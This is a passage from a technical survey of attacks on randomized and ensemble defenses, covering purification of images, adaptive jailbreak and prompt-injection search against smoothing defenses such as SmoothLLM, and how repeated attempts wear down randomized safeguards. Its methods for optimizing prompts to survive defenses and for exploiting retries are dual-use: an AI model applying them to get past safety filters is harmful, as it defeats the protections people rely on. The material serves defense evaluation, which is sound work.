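Randomness can also make evaluators underestimate a defense. If an attack stops at the first purification that yields a wrong label, the reported accuracy will be too low, because the next purification may give the right one. DiffAttack had reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues reran the attack and scored each image on 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.57%. Whether an attacker needs to succeed on average or only once depends on how many attempts the system allows, as the section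 on repeated attempts discusses.

Exact gradients may still not give the strongest attack, because EOT averages over purifications that behave differently. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that this averaging weakens the attack when the gradients conflict, so they concentrate on the vulnerable purifications. ARC uses similar reasoning, but for an ensemble with a few members rather than a purifier with a practically unlimited number of random outcomes. The argument in *DiffHammer* suggests that the 42% accuracy for DiffPure is an upper limit. *FlowPure* (2025), which proposes its own purifier, reports that none of the purifiers tested kept more than 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 17% on the harder CIFAR-100 against an attacker with full gradient access.

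Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, question the premise of purification, that a diffusion model pulls any image back toward natural ones and so away from the attack. They prove that a gradient attack in effect targets the diffusion model itself, so that its output follows an adversarial distribution. The attacker can optimize through the purifier as through any other neural network.

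Test-time defenses without diffusion have had similar problems. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* also examined SODEF, whose original evaluation had relied on the adjoint method as well. (Ensemble everything everywhere, a 2024 defense, comes up later with attacks on the aggregator.)

These attacks can require a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used approximate gradients left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy. A second attack reduced accuracy to about 28% but took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument that this computation is itself some protection, because a defense that merely takes ten times as long to attack has not become more robust. That is the right standard for judging a classifier's robustness, though a company worried about casual attackers might reasonably value the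 delay. The larger risk is that evaluators also lack the computing power for a proper attack. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier and evaluates it with 20 EOT draws, gives the computation required as its reason for testing only 512 images.

A November 2026 test in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* shows how hard it is to know when an attack has run long enough. The test evaluates purifiers on full-size images of the kind of web pages AI agents use. Its attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step, averages the loss over noise draws, and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Using eight draws per step instead of two made almost no difference. But extending the attack to 180 steps on 20 shopping pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points (uncertainty range 2.5 to 30) and a second purifier's by only 2.5.

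They also raised the bound to 128/255, and the two purifiers still kept 30% and 35% accuracy. A bound that large lets an attacker turn any image uniformly gray, which leaves the classifier nothing to base a decision on. A stronger attack must therefore exist, unless guessing would score about as well.

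## Searching for text that survives perturbation and resampling

Expectation over transformation, which looks for one input that works on average, also applies to text. SmoothLLM and similar defenses have two sources of randomness, the changes to the prompt and the words the model then samples, so the attacker averages over both:

$$\max_P\ p(P),\qquad p(P)=\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim T(P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim \mathrm{LLM}(Q)}\big[J(R)\big].$$

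Here $T(P)$ is the defense's distribution over altered copies of the prompt $P$, $Q$ is one such copy, $R$ is the model's reply to it, and $J(R)$ is 1 if the reply is a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. $p(P)$ is the share of copies that lead to a jailbreak. $P$ can be any text that still gets the attacker what they want.

The same objective works against a majority vote, because the chance of winning the vote rises with $p$. SmoothLLM with ten copies returns a harmful reply if at least six of them comply. A prompt that gets through on 30% of copies wins that vote 5% of the time, and one that gets through on 70% wins it 85% of the time. RA-LLM is stricter, since it refuses if at least five of its 20 copies do. The 70% prompt would pass only 24% of the time, but a 90% prompt would pass 96% of the time.

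GCG, by contrast, optimizes a suffix only to succeed as one exact string. The fragility of its suffixes is therefore weak evidence about suffixes optimized to survive changes.

Attackers also rarely maximize $p$ directly, because a single reply shows only success or failure. GCG instead raises the log-probability that the reply opens with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is". Averaging this log-probability over copies can favor the weaker prompt. Suppose prompt A produces the compliant opening with probability 0.6 on every copy, while prompt B does so with probability 0.95 on four-fifths of the copies and 0.001 on the rest. A has the better average log-probability, −0.51 against −1.42. But if a compliant opening leads to a compliant reply, B succeeds on 76% of copies and wins a vote of ten 93% of the time, while A wins that vote 63% of the time. An evaluator who averaged the log-probability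 would choose A and overrate the defense, much as the averaged attack made randomly chosen pairs of image classifiers look more robust than they were.

### From gradients to search

An attacker can perturb an image by stepping along the gradient, but on text the gradient only narrows the choice of edits. A 20-token suffix for Llama 2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, allows 640,000 single-token swaps. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would lower the loss. The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the current token, and it is usually inaccurate because the replacement token is too far away. GCG therefore draws 512 candidates from the promising swaps, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

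Random character changes make the gradient even less useful. A single altered letter can split a common word into several unusual tokens, so the token positions where GCG computed its gradient may not exist in the perturbed copy.

An attacker can also search without gradients, so the defense doesn't have to be differentiable. The attack in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) changes a suffix at random and keeps changes that make a compliant opening more likely. With a hand-written template around the request, it succeeded on every request for a dozen models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. It needs the model's output probabilities, which some companies don't reveal. When only the reply is visible, a second language model can write new candidates after reading the earlier failures, as PAIR does, or people can write them.

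Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and tried one on only a single defense of the twelve they tested. Against that defense, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%.

### The cost of averaging

Averaging every candidate's score over ten altered copies increases a standard GCG run from 256,000 evaluations to 2.56 million. Robey and colleagues needed about 90 minutes on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, to produce one ordinary suffix, so a suffix optimized this way would take about 15 hours if the time grows in proportion.

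They argue from such figures that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, and put SmoothLLM's advantage in queries at five to six orders of magnitude. With ten copies, the ratio is 25,600, a little over four orders. It also compares a one-time computation with a recurring one. The attacker searches once for a prompt that may work many times, while the defender runs ten copies of every request from every user. Like Athalye and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues don't count this much computation as real security, even if an attack needs a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours.

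Running several copies of each query matters less for attacks in which a language model proposes the candidates, because these attacks need far fewer candidates. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues stopped at 800 queries per scenario, which would become 8,000 model runs with ten copies of each query. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes the same multiplication in its test against SmoothLLM, where six copies require six model replies per candidate in each round. If the attacker sends these queries to the defended system, the defender runs the extra copies.

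The scores are also noisy. Scoring a prompt on $n$ copies estimates $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for a true rate of 0.3 is 0.14 with ten copies and 0.05 with 100. Ten copies are too few to tell similar candidates apart, since a prompt with a true rate of 0.3 outscores one with a rate of 0.4 about 24% of the time and ties with it another 17%.

Picking the best of a large batch makes the problem worse. Suppose all 512 candidates in a GCG step have a true rate of 0.3. If each is tested on ten copies, the winner will almost certainly score at least seven, and slightly more often than not eight or more. It would seem to beat the vote but would do so only 5% of the time. An attacker who keeps such winners makes no progress, and an evaluator who reports the result may credit the defense for the attack's failure.

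An attacker can correct for this noise by retesting the leading candidates on fresh copies. Scoring all 512 candidates on ten copies and then retesting the best 20 on 100 takes 7,120 runs per step, compared with 51,200 for scoring all 512 on 100 copies. The search needs more runs than it would without noise, but an attacker who can make them can still find a good prompt.

The vote hides progress from an attacker who sees only the final reply. Improving a prompt from $p=0.1$ to $p=0.3$ is a large step toward a working attack, yet a ten-copy vote still refuses the improved prompt 95% of the time. The attacker sees almost only refusals, much as an attacker on a rounding defense sees a zero gradient. An attacker who can query the model without the defense can avoid this problem by making the altered copies themselves and counting how many get through. This is straightforward for open models and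 for hosted models that the provider also offers without the defense.

### SmoothLLM's own adaptive test

Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. They first considered averaging GCG's loss over altered copies, but changing a suffix's characters can change the number of tokens it splits into. The gradient has one row per token, so the copies' gradients had different sizes and could not be added.

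They then built a surrogate that randomly replaces tokens instead of characters. Every copy keeps the same length, so GCG can average the gradients across copies. Suffixes optimized against this surrogate did no better on SmoothLLM with ten copies than suffixes made for the undefended model.

This result is weak evidence of robustness, because the surrogate is easier to beat than the defense. The surrogate alters only the suffix, while SmoothLLM alters the harmful request too. The surrogate also changes fewer tokens. Replacing 10% of the tokens in a 20-token suffix changes two, while swapping 10% of the characters in a 95-character suffix affects about seven or eight. A suffix that GCG has trained to tolerate two changed tokens may well fail when eight are changed.

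The attack also used the surrogate in the wrong place. Robey and colleagues state as a formal proposition that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and that GCG therefore cannot attack it adaptively. JPEG compression once looked like a defense for images for the same reason, until attackers used backward pass differentiable approximation, which needs a surrogate only for the gradient. GCG also needs a gradient only to choose its candidates. It could compute that gradient on the unaltered prompt and score the candidates on copies with real character changes, which would take the 2.56 million evaluations calculated above.

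The image defenses ME-Net and BaRT passed adaptive tests with similar flaws, in which the attackers knew the defense but still got poor gradients.

SmoothLLM's results also resemble one of the standard warning signs, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. In tests by Robey and colleagues, PAIR, which needs only the model's replies, got past SmoothLLM on Vicuna 47% of the time, while GCG, which uses the model's weights, succeeded 1% of the time. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because GCG may change only a suffix and PAIR may rewrite the whole prompt. Still, the results show that successful attacks existed outside the space GCG searched.

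A better adaptive version of GCG might still fail, because gibberish that works despite random changes to 10% of its characters may be rare, and for some models it may not exist.

### Prompts whose meaning survives

Readable prompts can survive character changes without being optimized to do so. The table shows attack success rates that Robey and colleagues measured with ten copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy. They used these settings for every model and attack, unlike in their headline results.

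| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Averaged over the four models, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success by 97% and PAIR's by 60%. With the settings fixed, PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of about six, rather than the factor of 29 in the headline results. A filter that rejects improbable text did slightly better than SmoothLLM against GCG, without running extra copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM's advantage over the filter is that it partly works against readable attack prompts, which matter more because they are harder to stop.

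*CCJA* (2025), which proposes an attack that uses coherent text, reports the same pattern. SmoothLLM was effective against GCG but less effective against readable prompts from AutoDAN and the new attack.

These tests mostly used prompts prepared against an undefended model. Some defenses look much weaker when the attack runs against them directly. When Ji and colleagues ran AutoDAN directly against erase-and-check on Vicuna, its success rate was 60%, up from 2% with prompts prepared in advance. For SmoothLLM with character swaps, the rate was 56% either way, so AutoDAN's prompts apparently worked despite the misspellings, even without being optimized for them.

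Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for PAIR in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. The table gives PAIR's success rates with prompts prepared in advance ("static") and with the attack run against the defended model ("direct").

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM, static | SmoothLLM, direct | SemanticSmooth, static | SemanticSmooth, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
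| Vicuna | 98% | 52% | 60% | 22% | 28% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 24% | 28% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 34% | 40% | 24% | 22% |

Direct attacks usually did a little better, though differences of a few points could be chance. They were also only mildly adaptive, because PAIR used the defended system's replies but nobody had redesigned it to score prompts on many altered copies. A search for a high $p$ would probably find stronger prompts, so the direct columns are better read as lower limits on what an attacker can achieve.

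Lin and colleagues propose a rival defense, which garbles each copy and then has a model rewrite it. PAIR, run directly against this defense, succeeded 22% of the time on Vicuna. Lin and colleagues had less reason to look for a stronger attack on their own system than on SmoothLLM. They also found that gibberish, though usually fragile, held up better on Qwen2.5, a more recent model than Vicuna or Llama 2, where SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success only from 19.4% to 12.0%.

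### An independent test of smoothing defenses

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), who had no competing defense to promote, collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources for *Breaking the Assumptions* and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the jailbreaks used role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios, and nobody had adapted them to any defense. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defense, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

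| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Semantic smoothing, 7 copies | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Self-denoised smoothing, 7 copies | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |

Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote. It halved the attack success rate on Granite, the only clear improvement in the table, but raised it on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a model filling gaps in a role-play prompt will tend to restore the role-play, because the remaining 70% of the text makes the missing parts easy to guess.

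They also suggest that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe because character noise weakened the refusal while the request stayed clear. The increase from 24% to 38% has a p-value of about 0.03, which could easily arise by chance among 30 comparisons between a defended model and its undefended version. But Hong and colleagues saw the same effect with different models and attacks, so it is probably real.

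The results are more damaging because these attacks were static. A defense that can't stop prompts copied from public websites has little chance of stopping prompts written to defeat it.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues ran the largest adaptive test of language model defenses. They describe nearly all attacks on prompts as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes new ones. They used four versions of this loop, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human effort.

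In the search version, a language model reads earlier attempts and the system's responses, then writes eight new candidates. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would reduce the search to random guessing. The program stores the best attempts of each length and style separately, so that one early success doesn't displace other approaches.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model gets five tries per session, with feedback after each. After 32 sessions, training adjusts the model's weights toward the tries that scored well. Against one defense, Data Sentinel, scores were low at first and jumped only once the attacker found a few partial successes to refine, so an evaluator who had stopped early would have judged the defense robust.

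The table gives the main automated result for each of the twelve defenses. For the agent benchmark, the results come mostly from the more vulnerable models tested.

| Approach | Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO, an optimized safety prompt | 98% |
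| Extra training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Extra training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Extra training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | About 90% or more |
| Filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The results also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and between 47% and 81% with one. The search had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker may lack. But each search was a single run, and several runs in parallel would probably have done better.

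Attacks optimized against an automated judge end up exploiting its mistakes. One reinforcement-learning attack raised its score just by repeating a string many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. A search against SmoothLLM would need the same check, because SmoothLLM's list of refusal phrases counts a confused reply as a jailbreak. Without the check, the search could end up optimizing for confused replies instead of real jailbreaks.

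Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues reached a similar result for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%.

### Stacked defenses and human attackers

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when several guardrails were combined. The clearest figures are for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, with a filter added in front. The median is calculated only from the scenarios where the search succeeded.

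| Filter added to MetaSecAlign | Attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 95% | 53.5 | 68% |
| Protect AI | 94% | 61 | 34% |
| Model Armor | 82% | 70 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 64% | 93 | 38% |

A benchmark's static attack succeeded at most 6% of the time against any of these combinations. A second layer made the adaptive search slower and sometimes less successful. This fits the earlier estimate that adding a layer with correlated failures helps, but much less than multiplying the layers' failure rates would suggest. The most protective filter also stopped the agent from completing nearly half of its ordinary tasks, so part of its protection came from blocking harmless text.

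The human attackers took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Human testers are clearly worth having, but the gap mostly reflects their number, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

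### How far the evidence reaches multi-sample defenses

Few of the twelve defenses use multiple samples, and none alters a prompt and takes a vote. MELON comes closest, since it runs the model twice and compares the results. The filters add a second model, but it receives the same unaltered text. The high attack success rates are therefore only indirect evidence about SmoothLLM or SecInfer.

The search would carry over easily, since it needs only a score for each candidate, and the share of altered copies that get through can serve as that score. The successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues print are also mostly ordinary prose. Many present the malicious action as a routine step that the agent must complete before the user's task, and a few wrong letters wouldn't change that meaning. Noisy scores and the extra copies would slow the search. Defenses that drop or summarize large parts of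 the text might remove the pretext, so they could resist these attacks better than defenses that only introduce misspellings.

Newer models are harder to attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used language models to attack other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 21 scenarios. The attackers' first messages succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, in which attackers could adapt to earlier replies, the success rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%. Adaptation may explain less of that rise than it seems to, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time.

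## What repeated attempts do to a randomized defense

A randomized defense makes new random choices for each query, so an attacker may succeed by resending an image or prompt that failed before. Tests that try each attack only once miss this risk.

### Sending the same input again

An attacker who keeps sending the same input to a randomized defense needs the model to answer wrongly only once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The paper assumes that queries are cheap and carry little risk.

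If the defense answers an input correctly with probability $p$ and makes fresh random choices each time, it answers all $N$ attempts correctly with probability $p^N$, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability $1-p^N$. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 50.

Suppose the defender fixes the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The defense then gives the same answer to the same input every time, so an attack that fails once will fail on every repeat. Lucas and colleagues write that $p^N$ can never exceed the accuracy of the fixed version, but this holds only on average. For a particular input, the defender may have picked one of the 2% of seeds on which the attack always works. Averaged over the possible seeds, the fixed version is right 98% of the time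 however often the attacker repeats the attack, while the random version withstands 50 attempts only 36% of the time.

They measured the effect of repeated attempts on randomized smoothing, which adds noise to several copies of an image and takes a majority vote. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and grouped the results to simulate votes of different sizes. The random version lost accuracy as the number of attempts grew, even with the 100 copies per vote that its designers had used. The fixed version's accuracy stayed level.

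### Aggregation without randomness

A fixed seed might also help the attacker because an attacker who knows the noise can optimize against it directly. Lucas and colleagues tested this by running PGD against fixed and random versions of three defenses. For smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the defense used about five noisy copies of the image. Most of the protection came from combining these copies, which a defender can do without making the noise unpredictable. The fixed and random versions of a defense that refines noisy images with an energy-based model also did about equally well.

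DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, was the exception. It kept 88% accuracy with random noise but 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns were as good as fully random noise.

One reason for the gap is that DiffPure classifies a single purified image, so a fixed seed leaves the attacker only one function to fool. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* estimates that the noise affects a purifier's output about 170 times as much as small input changes do. In its CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the noise varied and 23.7% when the noise was fixed and known to the attacker. Attacks built for one noise pattern depended heavily on that pattern. When they were tested on another, accuracy was 77.4%, compared with about 86% without an attack.

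Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) disagree with Lucas and colleagues. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, they conclude from similar tests that a purifier's robustness comes mainly from randomness. The purifiers they tested lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew all the noise, including any added by the denoising steps.

The attack in the 2023 comparison was probably also too weak. An attacker can average over three noise patterns exactly, so three patterns should protect much less well than unlimited ones. They protected nearly as well, which suggests that the attack computed its gradient for one pattern and the defense then used another. Later attacks with exact gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy to below 50%, so neither 67% nor 88% is a good estimate of its robustness.

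Part of the gap may remain under better attacks, because an image that fools one purification won't necessarily fool most of them. *Demystifying* classifies the extra robustness as gradient masking, but it still protects against an attacker who can't learn the noise and gets only one attempt. Repeated attempts can reduce that protection. If every image had an 88% chance of a correct label at each attempt, the random version would survive four attempts only 60% of the time, less than the fixed version's 67%. But if the same 12% of images failed every time and the rest never did, repeating the attack would not help the attacker.

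Kassis and colleagues measured how much majority voting helps DiffPure. When an attack counted as successful if any of ten purifications gave a wrong label at any step of the search, accuracy was 17.19%. When the majority of the ten determined the label, accuracy under the same type of attack was 39.45%. But an attack that made smooth, hard-to-notice changes across neighboring pixels reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 3.13%, even with a vote over 128 purifications.

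Fixed choices also make a defense easier to evaluate. Lucas and colleagues ran a grid search over small slices of the space around each image, which is practical when the model always gives the same answer at a given point. Of the images on which any of their methods could fool k-Winners-Take-All, the grid search succeeded on 95%, while one run of PGD succeeded on 63%. On an undefended model, the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap on k-Winners-Take-All was a sign of gradient masking.

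### Language models give different answers

Because language models sample their words, resending a refused prompt can get an answer even without a randomized defense. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B with 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. For 32% of the prompts, the model refused under some combinations and complied under others.

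With enough attempts, even a rare failure becomes likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak and no change to the settings. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one reply per request, choosing the most probable word at each step, 1.6% of requests produced harmful output. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74.0% did so at least once.

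Such figures are very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then with 10,000 attempts per request it would report at least one success for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 2 answered 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times each. Automatic judges found at least one success for between 50% and 100% of the requests, depending on the judge, but manual inspection put the figure at about 42%.

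The growth of success with the number of attempts rarely follows $1-p^N$ for a single value of $p$, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which tried random variations of each request, found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of $N$. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain this pattern by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests that never succeed is then about

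$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more requests have almost no chance of success, and the more slowly extra attempts pay off.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts on average. If every request has that chance, 64% of requests succeed within 50 attempts. If the chances follow a beta distribution with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=9.8$, which has the same average, only 31% succeed within 50 attempts and 61% within 1,000. Assuming independent attempts and equal chances across requests therefore gives the worst case for a given average.

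Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations of a request were less successful than another attack on the first attempt but more successful by the 15th. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success grows with attempts according to a clean power law, though it accepts that averaging over requests of unequal difficulty produces curves close to a power law.

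### Larger votes against more attempts

A vote changes each attempt's chance of success. The table applies to a fixed prompt, a majority vote and new random copies at every attempt.

| Copies per vote | One attempt, 20% chance per copy | 50 attempts, 20% chance per copy | One attempt, 40% chance per copy | 50 attempts, 40% chance per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Over 99.9% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
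| 5 | 5.8% | 95% | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 44% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 1.8% | 15% | Over 99.9% |

Five copies look useful in a single-attempt test of the 20% prompt but barely slow a persistent attacker. Twenty-five copies stop most persistent attackers but require 1,250 model runs over 50 attempts. The same protection against the 40% prompt would require about 280 copies per vote. For prompts above 50%, adding copies to the vote helps the attacker even on the first attempt.

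Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a similar contrast when they tested SemanticSmooth with five rewritten copies. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the per-attempt success rate of disguised harmful requests from about 50% to 33%. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts fell by only two and four percentage points. The defense held up better against repeated attempts on Gemma 2 9B, where that share fell from 97% to 54%.

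They also compared two defenses on Gemma that screen requests in different ways. SAGE has the model assess a request and answer it in one reply, so the model makes a new safety decision on each attempt. It stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but 12 of 100 harmful requests got through at least once in 100 attempts. A separate guard model stopped only 95.6% of attempts, yet 10 requests got through. If every request had the same chance of getting through on each attempt, these rates would imply about 18 requests for SAGE and 99 for the guard. The guard's failures were concentrated on a few requests, while SAGE's were spread more widely.

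Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step. When they turned off random sampling altogether, the number of requests that got past SAGE on Gemma fell from 12 to 0. On the undefended model, it fell from 97 to 74, so the change removed more than the ordinary variation in the model's answers.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applies the same idea without a second model. The system first generates the opening of a reply by always choosing the most probable word. If this opening is a refusal, the system keeps it, and otherwise it samples a reply as usual. An attacker who resends a refused prompt should get another refusal. However, Feng and colleagues note that deployed language models are not fully deterministic, so even fixed settings may not always give the same answer.

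### Jailbreakers can see the result

Someone attempting a jailbreak usually sees the reply at once and can resend the prompt or change it. But someone who injects a prompt through a web page or email may never learn whether it worked, unless the agent contacts them or makes some other change they can see. They may also get only one chance to influence a given task.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) indicates how much feedback helps an attacker. On 1,024 tasks for browser agents, the original injections succeeded 0.49% to 4.00% of the time. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the injections based on the agent's responses, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% against five other models. GPT-5.5's initial rate was 0.49%, and 64 independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded on at most 27% of tasks. Much of the increase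 must therefore have come from improving the injections, which an attacker without feedback can't do in the same way.

Attackers also succeed more often against stronger models when they can make more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon without its external defenses. The model resisted the attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries, but in only 66% when the attacker had up to 320. The attacking agents saw detailed scores, but Kurakin and colleagues note that some attacks trained by reinforcement learning need only a success-or-failure signal for each attempt.

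An injector without feedback can make up for it by reaching many agents. If an email reaches 1,000 agents and each has an independent 0.5% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect five successes, and an attacker who needs only one victim is over 99% likely to succeed. If all 1,000 agents instead processed identical inputs with the same seed, they would all obey or all resist. The expected number of victims would still be five, but there would be a 0.5% chance that every agent obeyed. Real agents have different tasks and surrounding text, so their results would fall somewhere between these cases.

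The injector can also test injections on their own account and send out only the version that works best. Resending a failed injection is less efficient than trying different ones. For a small open model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that ten attempts with different prompts would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ten with the same prompt. These estimates come from two replies to each of 174 prompts, and a single injection already worked nearly half the time.

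### Making retries harder

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness still helps against attackers who improve their inputs by querying the system. It makes the scores noisy, which slows the search for better prompts. A fixed seed gives the attacker cleaner feedback. If the attacker learns the seed, they can also optimize against the exact choices the defense will make, and smoothing loses its certificate.

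An attacker can get around a fixed answer by changing the input. If the system derives its seed from the prompt, adding a space may be enough to produce new random choices. Using the same seed for every prompt prevents this, but the attacker can still look for wording that gets through. When Zhang and colleagues tested their guard model on Llama 3.1 8B, 13 of 100 requests got through when the attacker resent one disguised version of each, and 57 did when the wording varied. They also tried to reduce trivial variants to one standard form, for example by removing differences in capitalization and spacing, but this didn't make any of the attack's random variants identical.

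Fixed answers also have a drawback for ordinary users. If the system wrongly refuses a harmless request, it will refuse the same request again, while a random defense might accept it the second time.

Rate limits, monitoring and account bans address retries directly, whether or not the defense is random. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and each failure leads to a ban with probability $d$. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds before being banned with probability

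$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)d}.$$

With $s=0.02$ and $d=0.05$, the attacker's chance of success is 29%, whereas without bans the attacker would eventually succeed. The calculation assumes one account, and an attacker who can open ten has a much better chance. Bans don't protect a model that people can download and run themselves.

Monitoring works only if the system connects one attempt with the next. The models in Jain and colleagues' 15-round test had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not detect the probing. A multi-sample defense could record close votes as well as refusals, since a prompt that repeatedly gets two of five votes is more worrying than one that gets none. Kassis and colleagues point out that a login system can lock someone out after about ten attempts, but spam and phishing filters often have no such limit. An attacker can resend the same message to those filters from another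 address.

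## Attacking the rule that combines the answers

A defense that queries several members must combine their outputs into one decision, and an attacker can target the rule that does this. Some rules make a weak ensemble look strong because they ruin the gradients an attacker would use, but they leave its members as easy to fool as before. Others check whether the members agree, but an attacker can optimize for agreement too.

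### CrossMax and the missing gradient

The usual way to combine image classifiers is to average their raw scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, object that an attacker can then concentrate on one member and push its score for the wrong label so high that it outweighs the rest. Their alternative, CrossMax, borrows an idea from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by exaggerating. It has three steps:

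1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that every member gives its favorite label a 0.
2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. For each label, take the median across members, and choose the label with the highest median.

Suppose two members give "cat" and "dog" scores of (5, 3) and (4, 1), and an attacker has pushed a third member's scores to (0, 20). The averages are 3 for cat and 8 for dog, so the mean gives the wrong answer. After step 1, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). Step 2 changes nothing because the highest score for each label is already 0. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so CrossMax outputs "cat", and would even if the third member's original dog score were 200.

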